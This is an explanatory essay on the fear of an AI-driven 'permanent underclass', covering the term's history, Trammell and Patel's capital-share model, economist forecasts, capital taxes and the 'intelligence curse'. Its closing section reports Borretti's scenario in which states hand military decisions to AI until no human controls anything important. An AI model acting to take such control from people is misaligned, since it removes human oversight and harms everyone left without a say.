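# Wealth concentration before advanced AI and the race to escape a "permanent underclass"

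## The fear of a permanent underclass and what it assumes

"Permanent underclass" is a phrase that people in the artificial intelligence industry use for those who would own little when AI replaces human labour, and who could never rise afterwards. The argument is that most people live on wages, and if machines come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people can, wages would stop being a way to get rich, and perhaps a way to live. The income from that work would go to whoever owns the machines. People who own a large part of them at that point would stay rich, and people who own nothing would stay poor, however able or hard-working they are. Anyone who believes this has a reason to acquire a claim on future AI income now, usually through shares in an AI company or in the assets AI runs on, such as data centres.

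If many households, investors and companies act at once on the belief that a permanent underclass is coming, the result may be a race that wastes a great deal and makes AI more dangerous. Whether that happens depends partly on whether the belief is true and partly on how many people seriously hold it. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a future in which class positions are "frozen in time" and everyone without capital lives on welfare at best. She also called the phrase "a meme and a hyperbole", and did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed it.

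### Where the phrase came from

The word "underclass" entered English through the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, whose book *Challenge to Affluence* (1963) dealt with poverty in a prosperous United States. According to *READING*, the economist Brad DeLong's notes on the book (2026), Myrdal thought that with automation, farms and factories needed fewer unskilled workers and more people with schooling, and that large firms made this worse by hiring on credentials and interviews. So an economic recovery would bring overtime for some workers and years of unemployment for others. Myrdal did not blame the machines alone, because the same machines raised wages in Sweden, where labour was scarce and the state paid for retraining and relocation.

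A year later the American activist Tom Kahn applied the word only to workers and would-be workers. Kahn argued, according to Robert Aponte's history of the concept, that the long-term unemployed were slipping into an "under-class" because their unemployment looked permanent. Ken Auletta's New Yorker articles of 1981 made the word familiar to middle-class readers, and many writers came to use it instead for the supposed conduct of the inner-city poor, often as a racial code word.

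Myrdal's forecast failed almost at once. DeLong notes that the decade after the book was one of the strongest for growth in modern American history, and that unemployment fell sharply. That is a reason for caution about similar forecasts now, but a limited one, because the current fear is different. Myrdal feared machines that replaced some kinds of labour and raised the demand for others, so he recommended a lot of education as a way out. People now fear machines that would do the educated work too. DeLong still takes the long-run worry seriously and compares it with South Africa today, where a small, highly productive core pays well but employs few people, and unemployment is above 30 percent.

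The AI version of this fear draws on several essays. The best known is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Aschenbrenner seems never to have used the phrase "permanent underclass" in public, according to Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a social-media analysis from August 2026. Essays by Rudolf Laine in late 2024 and by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel a year later supplied more of the economic argument.

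In San Francisco, the phrase "permanent underclass" began as an inside joke. In the version City Journal describes, you have a certain number of months to escape the permanent underclass, and the number is the joker's guess at how long AI will take to automate almost all work. Jayden, who hosts Members of Technical Staff, a podcast about the city's tech culture, runs the X account @creatine_cycle. On December 31, 2025, he posted, "2026 will be your year. 2027 welcome to the permanent underclass".

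Kyle Chayka's column in The New Yorker spread the phrase beyond the industry. Pulsar found that people had previously used it occasionally as shorthand for inequality, with no particular link to AI. Sun's essay *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass*, which the New York Times published on April 30, 2026, drew on more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy people. She wrote that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario, and she repeats the passage in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a companion post on her site, jasmi.news. Within a month, Senator Elizabeth Warren had used the phrase in an op-ed for TIME.

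By the summer of 2026, people were using "permanent underclass" to mean many different things. Pulsar found people applying it to Americans who had missed the cheap mortgages available before 2022, and cryptocurrency promoters using it to sell coins. The frequency of the phrase is therefore a poor measure of how many people hold the belief.

### One household before and after

A hypothetical couple earns $95,000 a year in wages and $5,000 from $100,000 in shares, a 5 percent return. The shares are capital, the economists' term for assets that produce income, which also include machines, buildings, land and data centres. The couple gets 95 percent of its income from labour and 5 percent from capital. Their neighbours earn the same wages but own $2 million in shares, so at the same return their income is $195,000, about twice as much. For a whole country, the labour share is the part of national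 income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets.

Now suppose that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do most human work and greatly speed up economic growth. During the transition, as AI takes over that work, both families lose their wages. Capital becomes more productive, and its return doubles to 10 percent. The couple now live on $10,000 and the neighbours on $200,000. The neighbours used to have twice the couple's income and now have twenty times as much, the same ratio as their wealth.

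The gap also stops closing. With wages, the couple could save $20,000 a year, reinvest their returns and double their wealth within four years. Without wages, if both families save half of the income from their shares, both fortunes grow by 5 percent a year and the ratio stays at twenty to one for good. This fixed ratio is what makes the underclass "permanent", and it depends on the example's assumptions that there are no taxes, no gifts, no bad investments and no heirs who spend the money.

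Equity is ownership of a company, and technology firms often pay their staff partly in it. If the couple's daughter joins an AI company, receives 0.01 percent of its shares, and investors later value the company at $100 billion, she owns $10 million, five times the neighbours' fortune. The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. If a savings account pays 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, the real rate is about 2 percent. The couple can give up $100 of spending this year and buy about $102 worth of goods, at today's prices, next year. The real rate is the reward for postponing spending. Everyone who borrows or lends helps to set it, so it is one way to look for what investors as a group expect.

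### Five claims

The step from "AI will be very capable" to "people are racing to own it" takes five claims:

1. AI replaces most human labour.
2. The income from that work goes to the owners of capital.
3. The people who own capital now keep their claims through the transition.
4. What a person or company does now changes its later share.
5. People are acting on this belief, and not on ordinary motives such as pay, profit, curiosity or status.

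The first four assumptions would make racing sensible even if they were uncertain, since someone who sees even a one-in-five chance of permanent exclusion might give up a lot to guard against it. Belief in them is enough to start a race, even if they are false.

Economists most contest the claim that AI will replace most labour. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has answered the underclass theory with the Jevons paradox, in which people often buy so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total use rises. On this view, cheap AI work would enlarge the economy and create jobs. Sun replies in her companion post that more demand for a product means more demand for people only while some step still needs a person. Coding agents have so far raised demand for senior engineers and lowered it for juniors, and better agents could remove the need for seniors too.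 But she also told Truex that AI researchers generalise too freely from programming. Code comes with vast amounts of public training data, the context is already on the computer, and anyone can check whether the program runs. Work that depends on tacit knowledge or on meeting and persuading people has few of these advantages.

In *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, the engineer swyx accepts that gaps will widen but not that they will be permanent. He argues that people who use AI with initiative can climb, because it lets them learn to code, learn English or start a company faster than ever. This is a good answer if AI makes workers more productive, but it doesn't address the fear that nobody will pay for human initiative because machines will have more of it.

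Even if AI replaces most labour, some of the income could go to people other than owners. Strong competition between AI companies could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. The economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards care, coaching and other work in which people value the human element, and wages from that work would support labour's share of income. Sun doubts that this would protect many workers, since many people, including wealthy people, already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. She also expects new AI-based firms with few employees to take customers from older firms, which would lower labour's share even if no existing firm dismissed anyone. Trammell and Patel go further, arguing that owners would end up with nearly everything.

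Whether present owners would keep what they have depends on politics as much as economics. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, points out that the people who might form the underclass can still vote. The American government could tax AI companies, expropriate them or forbid some kinds of automation. Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, proposes a tax on the energy that data centres use. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters shut out of a booming economy would be furious and might prevent the boom from happening. There is a small precedent in China. Sun cites a Beijing arbitration ruling that dismissing a worker because AI can do the job breaks the labour contract law.

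Such measures weaken both the fear and the reason to race, because a stake that the state may tax away is worth less, and a person with a guaranteed income needs it less. Leicht worries more about people outside the United States, because these protections are American and the other 193 countries, by his count, have no frontier AI developer of their own to tax. If he is right, a tailor in Milan has more to fear than an engineer in San Francisco, although the engineer worries more. Laine and the blogger Scott Alexander disagree about how much wealth held today would matter after advanced AI arrives.

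People in the industry discuss much less whether acting now would make a big difference. If the couple in the example double their savings before the transition, they end up with $20,000 a year, while their neighbours get $200,000. A household on ordinary wages can do very little if the transition is two years away, and if it is thirty years away, the advice amounts to saving for retirement. The claim that acting now matters is most plausible for people who can get equity in a fast-growing AI company, and for the companies themselves, if an early lead lasts.

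Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 podcast interview with Sun lists several motives among the people building frontier AI. They include fear of the underclass, genuine optimism for humanity, a conviction that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and a belief in building humanity's worthy successor.

### Three kinds of race

People use "the race" loosely for three different contests. One is a savings race, in which households and investors accumulate more because their relative wealth at the transition will determine their later share. If two households both double their wealth, neither gains on the other, and both have gone without things they wanted. Savers bear much of this loss themselves. Households with nothing to spare also lose, because they fall further behind without having made any choice.

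The contest for jobs that carry equity is narrower, because only a few companies offer them. People who compete for these jobs work long hours and give up careers they might have preferred. Pulsar links the fear to founders working a "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The contest also affects other employers, who lose staff, and people who live nearby. Tech Brew's *The new tech elite is here* reports that the new AI wealth has helped to drive up housing prices in San Francisco, where even a six-figure salary can now feel lacklustre.

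In a developer race, AI companies move faster or spend less on safety to reach advanced AI first. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, keeps much of the gain if it wins, but a serious accident could harm anyone, including people who are not competing, own no shares and never accepted the risk. Because the lab would bear only a small part of the total loss, it has a reason to take more risk than the public would choose.

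The contests can intensify one another, since savings pay for chips and equity attracts engineers. But they can also proceed independently. A family that buys a few more shares in an index fund out of worry adds almost nothing to the danger from AI, and a lab can race for market share without considering who ends up in which class.

### What would count as evidence

People's own statements are the weakest evidence that the fear drives their behaviour. Sun told Truex that young people in Silicon Valley commonly explain a job choice as a way to escape the permanent underclass. Some of them mean it, some are joking, and some may find it a more flattering reason than money. Executives' statements have a different problem, since a prediction that AI will replace most workers also implies that AI companies will be worth a lot. Sun thinks Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were sincere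 about disruption, because both softened their language as public offerings approached and the political backlash grew. That inference is fair but not strong, because talk that puts off voters and public shareholders may earlier have appealed to private investors.

Behaviour that fits the belief is better evidence, and there is a lot of it, but most of it also fits ordinary self-interest. Swyx, using figures from 2025, reports that OpenAI gave every employee a $1.5 million bonus, and that Anthropic's valuation rose from $4 billion to $183 billion in two years. Those sums are reason enough to want a job at either company, even for someone who doesn't fear a permanent underclass. The same goes for companies, which raced for patents and market share long before anyone expected AI to replace labour.

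Behaviour that ordinary profit-seeking does not explain would be evidence that people believe present stakes will settle everything. An engineer might turn down a better-paid job for equity that is worth less on any normal forecast and pays off only if AI replaces labour. Households might cut their spending to buy AI shares with a lower risk-adjusted expected return than other investments. A lab might rush out a model at a commercial loss because it expects the first company across some threshold to stay ahead for good. Such cases are hard to find and interpret, since people also give up money for curiosity, loyalty or prestige. Behaviour can also be evidence against the belief, since a founder who gives away most of a fortune, or a company that lets a rival catch up, either does not hold it or cares more about something else.

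## Trammell and Patel's case that capital owners would take nearly all income

The fullest economic argument that automation would send income to the owners of capital is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. They predict that once machines can replace workers throughout the economy, "approximately everything will eventually belong" to the people who are wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs. They do not say when this will happen.

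The title alludes to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, partly because a large fortune can pay for better managers. Trammell and Patel accept both points but think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers until now. They think he is probably right about a future in which capital no longer needs workers.

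### Why more capital has raised wages so far

A worker with two hands gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third. So when rich people accumulate capital faster than the workforce grows, each new machine earns its owner less, and workers earn more because they each have more equipment to use. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and they earn less in total than before.

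The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is about 0.5. Economists often describe an economy with a production function that holds σ constant:

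Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and a is the weight on capital. L is effective labour, the number of workers multiplied by what technology lets each of them do. If competition gives capital and labour what one more unit of each would add to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose a is one third and K and L both start at 1. Capital income is then half of labour income, or 33 percent of the total. Now suppose capital rises tenfold while labour stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which lowers capital's share to about 5 percent. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and the ratio rises to 1.58, which raises capital's share to about 61 percent. If σ is 1, the shares don't change.

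| σ | Capital's share after the tenfold rise | Output | Total wages | Total capital income | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.2 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 0.22 |
| 2 | 61% | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 5.4 | × 0.54 |

In the top row, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a fifth of what they used to, like the oasis owners. In the bottom row, their income grows far more than wages do, but total wages still rise by about 70 percent. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share of income falls, and Trammell and Patel say in a later note that wages could be very high even in an automated economy.

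Most evidence puts σ below 1 for the economy so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots doing equivalent work, a 1 percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1 percent improvement in the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots instead. And if capital could already multiply without more workers, each advance in technology should have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

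Capital's share of income in rich countries has moved between 20 and 40 percent over that time. It did not collapse as machines multiplied, because labour-saving technology raised effective labour at about the same pace. Piketty's contrary evidence comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output than before or since. If σ were below 1, scarce capital should have taken a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and changing prices. Trammell and Patel have the stronger argument, because two countries during and after wartime are weak evidence for a claim about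 centuries.

### Whether labour's share could fall to zero

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, but nothing that anyone values would depend on it. The supply of workers would no longer limit how much capital could be put to use, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) would rise above 1, and owners who kept accumulating capital would take an ever larger share of income.

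The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but not that it would approach 100 percent. He sees two ways it could get there: machines and people could become perfect substitutes, with an infinite σ, or capital could grow without limit relative to labour. But perfect substitution is not enough by itself. With an infinite σ the formula becomes Y = aK + (1 − a)L, so each worker still adds a fixed amount to output, and labour's share vanishes only as K grows. The outcome therefore depends on how much capital grows. With σ at 2, capital's share reaches 95 percent only after capital has risen about 1,400-fold relative to labour.

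Albrecht doubts that savers would keep accumulating capital for that long. They add machines only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly, and he thinks it could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value each year. Investors would then need a return of at least 33 percent before depreciation. In the example with σ at 2, the return on capital falls towards one third of its starting level as capital accumulates. If machines earn 12 percent before depreciation today, their return would fall towards 4 percent, and savers would stop adding machines long before labour's share disappeared. Capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

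Trammell and Patel expect technology to raise the return on capital to many times 5 percent, because robot factories could build more robot factories. A factory that copied itself once a year would return about 100 percent, far more than Albrecht's 33 percent. Albrecht objects that returns would have to stay that high forever, no matter how many machines there were, and that land or energy might run short first. This is a good reason to doubt endless accumulation, but it wouldn't help workers much, because scarce land enriches landowners. Trammell and Patel expect the owners of natural resources, who now receive about 5 percent of income, to receive nearly all of it in the very distant future.

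The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Albrecht asks how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario where it has already replaced all of it. That objection is fair for the endpoint, but people alive now would first have to live through the transition, where Albrecht's argument is strongest. If capital's share stopped at 70 percent, inequality would be high, but many workers would still have wages to save from and some could become capital owners, so there would be no permanent underclass.

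### Whether people would run out of uses for AI

Capital's share also depends on what people want to buy. If households buy a hundred times as much of what AI produces, but the price falls to 1/200 of what it was, they spend half as much on it as before. AI's share of the economy could therefore shrink even as AI improved enormously.

Trammell discussed this possibility in June 2026 with Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Computing has followed this pattern. The number of transistors in the world has multiplied by trillions, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited. Moore's law is the observation that chips get cheaper at a steady pace. Trammell offered a pessimistic reading of it, in which the value of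 computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it so fast.

Automating every step in making some good could speed this up. Trammell noted that nothing has yet reached that point. In the American computer and electronics industry, capital receives only about half of the income once one counts labour across the supply chain, and that labour keeps the products scarce. If machines took over every step, the products could become so plentiful that nobody would pay much for more of them. Spending would then shift to things people want other people to provide.

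Imas calls this the relational sector, and he thinks it could include far more than ballet dancers and baristas. A doctor's job might qualify if AI did the paperwork and the diagnosis but patients would pay more to hear the result from a person. In one of his experiments, where people could buy an art print with real money, they valued a unique print much more when a person had made it than when AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not. This is evidence that people pay for a connection with a particular person, but it doesn't show how much of a whole economy such purchases could support, and Imas says economists lack the data to estimate that.

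Trammell expects the opposite, though he says it could go either way. He suggests that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI may already have started to reverse the trend in computing. Patel says that an H100, a type of AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have appeared since. He attributes this to smarter models, which have made computing time more valuable.

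Capital owners could also end up with nearly all income if only a few people had unlimited appetites. Someone who wants to fill other planets with factories never has enough capital, so they would save more than someone who wants a good therapist and a nice restaurant, and would eventually own most of the wealth. The economy would then mostly produce what the factory builder wants. Imas replied that industrial tycoons have usually wanted admiration and ended up building libraries, but he said he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few exceptions were enough to produce this outcome.

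### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell, surveyed five groups about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave overall forecasts, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is at least as cheap and reliable.

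Workers received 55.5 percent of output in 2025. The median economist expects their share to be 50 percent in 2050, or 45 percent if AI progress is rapid. People who work on AI, in companies or in policy, expect 40 percent in the rapid case. These would be large declines, but they would leave labour's share far above zero. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, capital would have to rise only about 2.3-fold relative to labour to reduce labour's share from 55.5 to 45 percent.

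The richest tenth of households held 71.2 percent of American wealth in 2023. Economists expect that share to reach 75 percent in 2050, or 80 percent with rapid progress, which would be the highest since the late 1930s. The accurate forecasters expect 75 percent even with rapid progress. Economists also expect median household income to rise in the rapid case, from $80,610 in 2023 to about $100,000 in 2050, after inflation.

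Economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance, based on what they had seen by February 2026. Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who did were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers. A forecast for 2050 also can't refute a claim about the twenty-second century. Still, a permanent underclass within a few years is far outside the range of what these economists consider likely, even when they assume very rapid progress.

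Scenario models can produce much faster change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, traces three paths to 2030. In the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work, output is 32 percent larger, unemployment nears 12 percent, and labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages would then barely change, while owners' income would rise by about 80 percent. The economists in the survey also reached 45 percent under rapid progress, but twenty years later. The extreme path shows what would follow from its assumptions, and Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

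### Why unequal fortunes would keep diverging

A high capital share matters for inequality because few people own much capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate, typically a family home, makes up about half of the poorer half's wealth, and it is nearly useless for running an automated economy. A median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its price pays for the building and the neighbourhood, which don't help to make robots.

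The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Given the actual distribution of shares, Trammell and Patel think it could reach about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

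It would stay there only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. The couple with $100,000 in shares and their neighbours with $2 million stayed at twenty to one because both families earned 10 percent and saved half of it. If the neighbours save 80 percent instead, because they need less of their income to live on, they are about 82 times as rich after fifty years. If they also earn 12 percent, they are about 170 times as rich. In the past, such accumulation lowered returns and raised the couple's wages, but with full automation it would do neither.

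Some of the forces that break up fortunes could also weaken. Today young people save from their wages and by retirement own capital that makes the next generation of workers more productive and better paid. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had and passed on. An heir who squandered a fortune could not rebuild it by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to set up trusts that leave wealth to descendants but prevent them from spending it quickly. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes underused workers more productive.

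In Trammell and Patel's account, a patient family could overtake a richer one that spent freely. But someone with no capital and no wages can't save at all, so becoming an owner would be much harder than overtaking a richer one.

Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a lasting share to accumulate capital as early as possible, join or found a private AI company, and take unusually large risks. They write, "You will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up." The advice is for people who care about their relative position. It would be reckless for someone who only wants to live well, since a small diversified holding might be worth a great deal in a rapidly growing economy.

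### Whether small savers can buy in

The advice to join a private company rests on a claim that the public is losing access to the best returns. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders can't easily value secret technology, and publishing it would destroy some of its value, so a private firm gets a better price from a few large investors who can examine it closely than from the general public. While such a firm grows fastest, only its founders, early employees and large backers share in the gains. They observed that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, while an ordinary retirement account could not.

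The trend might also reinforce itself. Companies accept the costs of a stock-market listing because it gives them access to many more investors. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to list in order to raise money from everyone else.

If private firms hold 19 percent of corporate capital, the public can still buy into most of the rest, so "closed" is too strong. Listed companies also own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. By June 2026 Trammell was less worried. He told Patel that well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies above a very small size is private, and that if he had to guess, investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before too long, and Anthropic has since filed to do so. A listing lets small savers buy in, but at a price that already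 reflects much of the earlier growth.

Imas added that the gains may not go to AI companies. Electricity mostly enriched the people and firms that used it, while social media mostly enriched the platforms. If freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI would be more like electricity, and investors in an ordinary index fund would receive much of the benefit. Trammell replied that when many companies are close to the frontier, none of them can slow down for safety without falling behind. His alternative is for one company to have a comfortable lead and for the public to own its shares widely, which would spread the gains without a close race between developers.

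### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and might give every newborn a starting sum. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and around half of what they leave is savings they did not live long enough to use. A tax on bequests should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would.

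Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. In an economy that depends on labour, lower saving makes people poorer, but long-run growth still comes from better technology. In a fully automated economy, output is roughly proportional to capital, so the growth rate equals the share of output that people save times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. Suppose each $100 of capital produces $40 a year and loses $10 to depreciation. If people save half of output, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. If a tax persuades them to save only 40 percent, it grows by 6 percent, and after twenty years it is less than half as large as it would have been. Trammell and Patel would accept slower growth because they think hardly anything else could limit inequality.

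Owners could also shift their capital to countries with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, an investor who starts with equal capital in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a 100 percent return, it takes a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, and a country that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for the others to punish. Trammell and Patel therefore want the tax to be global, though they admit that international agreement would be harder to reach than it is today.

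Albrecht thinks even a perfectly enforced global tax would hurt the people it was meant to help. If savers insist on keeping 4 percent and the government takes a fifth of their return, capital has to earn 5 percent before tax. People build fewer machines until returns rise to that level, which leaves workers with less equipment and lowers their wages. The easier it is for firms to replace labour with capital, the more the tax shrinks the stock of capital. So the features of AI that would make inequality rise sharply also make the tax a bad way to protect wages.

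This objection is strong while wages matter but weakens as they disappear. It also concerns only wages, and a government could give the tax revenue to the people whose wages fell. Zvi similarly argues that transfers can obviously reduce inequality and can also raise workers' consumption. Whether workers would be better off depends on how much capital accumulation the tax prevented and how much of the revenue they received.

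Other critics prefer a tax on consumption. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would still let ownership of capital concentrate, and they want to spread ownership because it brings political power.

Zvi grants that their conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several they leave unstated, including that people rather than AI systems would own the capital and that property rights would survive. Even if all the premises held, he doesn't see why inequality as such would be a problem. If average income were $1 million a year and 95 percent of it went to capital, a 5 percent tax on capital income would pay every person $47,500. Someone with $1 billion a year from capital would still have nearly ten thousand times the income of a person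 on the average wage of $50,000, and Patel objects to inequality on that scale. But the tax would remove the threat of destitution, which is an ordinary household's most urgent reason to join a savings race. Zvi takes seriously one argument against great fortunes, that people with enough wealth can turn it into political power. They could use that power to block even this small tax.

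## Whether wealth held today would still count after the transition

Trammell and Patel assume that a share bought today will still entitle its owner to income once machines do the work. People who expect AI to become extremely capable disagree about this assumption and about whether the income would buy anything worth the sacrifice.

### Why money might buy more than it does now

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), disputes the common claim that money won't matter after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid to do. Laine starts by observing that talent is hard to buy with money today. Employers who lack talent in a field can't easily recognise it in others, very few people have it, and those who do often care more about their work than their pay. That is why investors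 with billions back small teams of founders instead of hiring staff to do the same thing.

AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who could pay for the chips could run many copies of the best AI researcher and have them work on anything. A venture capital fund could turn money directly into hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for founders. A gifted person with no money would have almost no way to rise, except perhaps in politics. Laine doesn't expect governments to reduce inequality afterwards, and cites Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large falls in inequality in the past to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. In Laine's best case, the world resembles a much richer and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but status comes from family connections, such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

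In the discussion under Laine's essay, one reader objected that Google had more money, data and chips than its rivals and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't refute Laine's argument, because Google was still competing for human talent. Another reader made the stronger objection that once AI labour is cheap, value moves to whatever remains scarce, so a nuclear power plant and the same sum in cash could end up worth very different amounts. Scott Alexander made a related point in an earlier reply to Laine, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, noting that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. Capital as a whole could matter more than ever even if many of the stakes people are scrambling for turn out badly.

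### States that no longer need their people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses more on governments than on savings. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. A government funded by oil needs little more than wells, trucks and ports, so it has less reason to build schools, roads and fair courts than one funded by taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger version of this effect on every government, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and AI could do that too. They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

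Their own examples show that the incentive does not determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, think rulers share resource income when they fear losing power. If AI also does the work of soldiers and police, rulers would have less to fear and, on this account, less reason to share.

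Norway escaped the resource curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The precedent is fairly good for citizens of such countries, but Laine puts the share of people living in a liberal democracy at only about 13 percent.

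The intelligence curse strengthens the case for buying a stake, since a person whom the state won't support needs savings, but it also makes that stake less secure. Governments protect property partly for the same reason they build schools, which is to make people more productive. People work and invest more when they can keep the proceeds. A state that doesn't need its people's work or investment therefore has less reason to protect their shares.

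### Whether owners could keep what they have

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti (2026) describes a pyramid with AI systems and robots at the base, doing all the work, and the state at the top, enforcing property rights. Shareholders are a thin layer in between that neither the machines nor the state needs. In a serious war, the state would want the shareholders' factories and planes. If they refused, it could arrest them and change the names in a database, and the machines would keep making missiles. Seizing businesses today reduces their output because the people who run them stop trying, whereas obedient AI would keep working under any owner.

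Borretti does not think officials would keep control much longer. People are slow and need sleep, so a state that let AI make its military decisions would beat one that waited for its president to make them. Eventually no human would control anything important, including people who owned shares in Anthropic.

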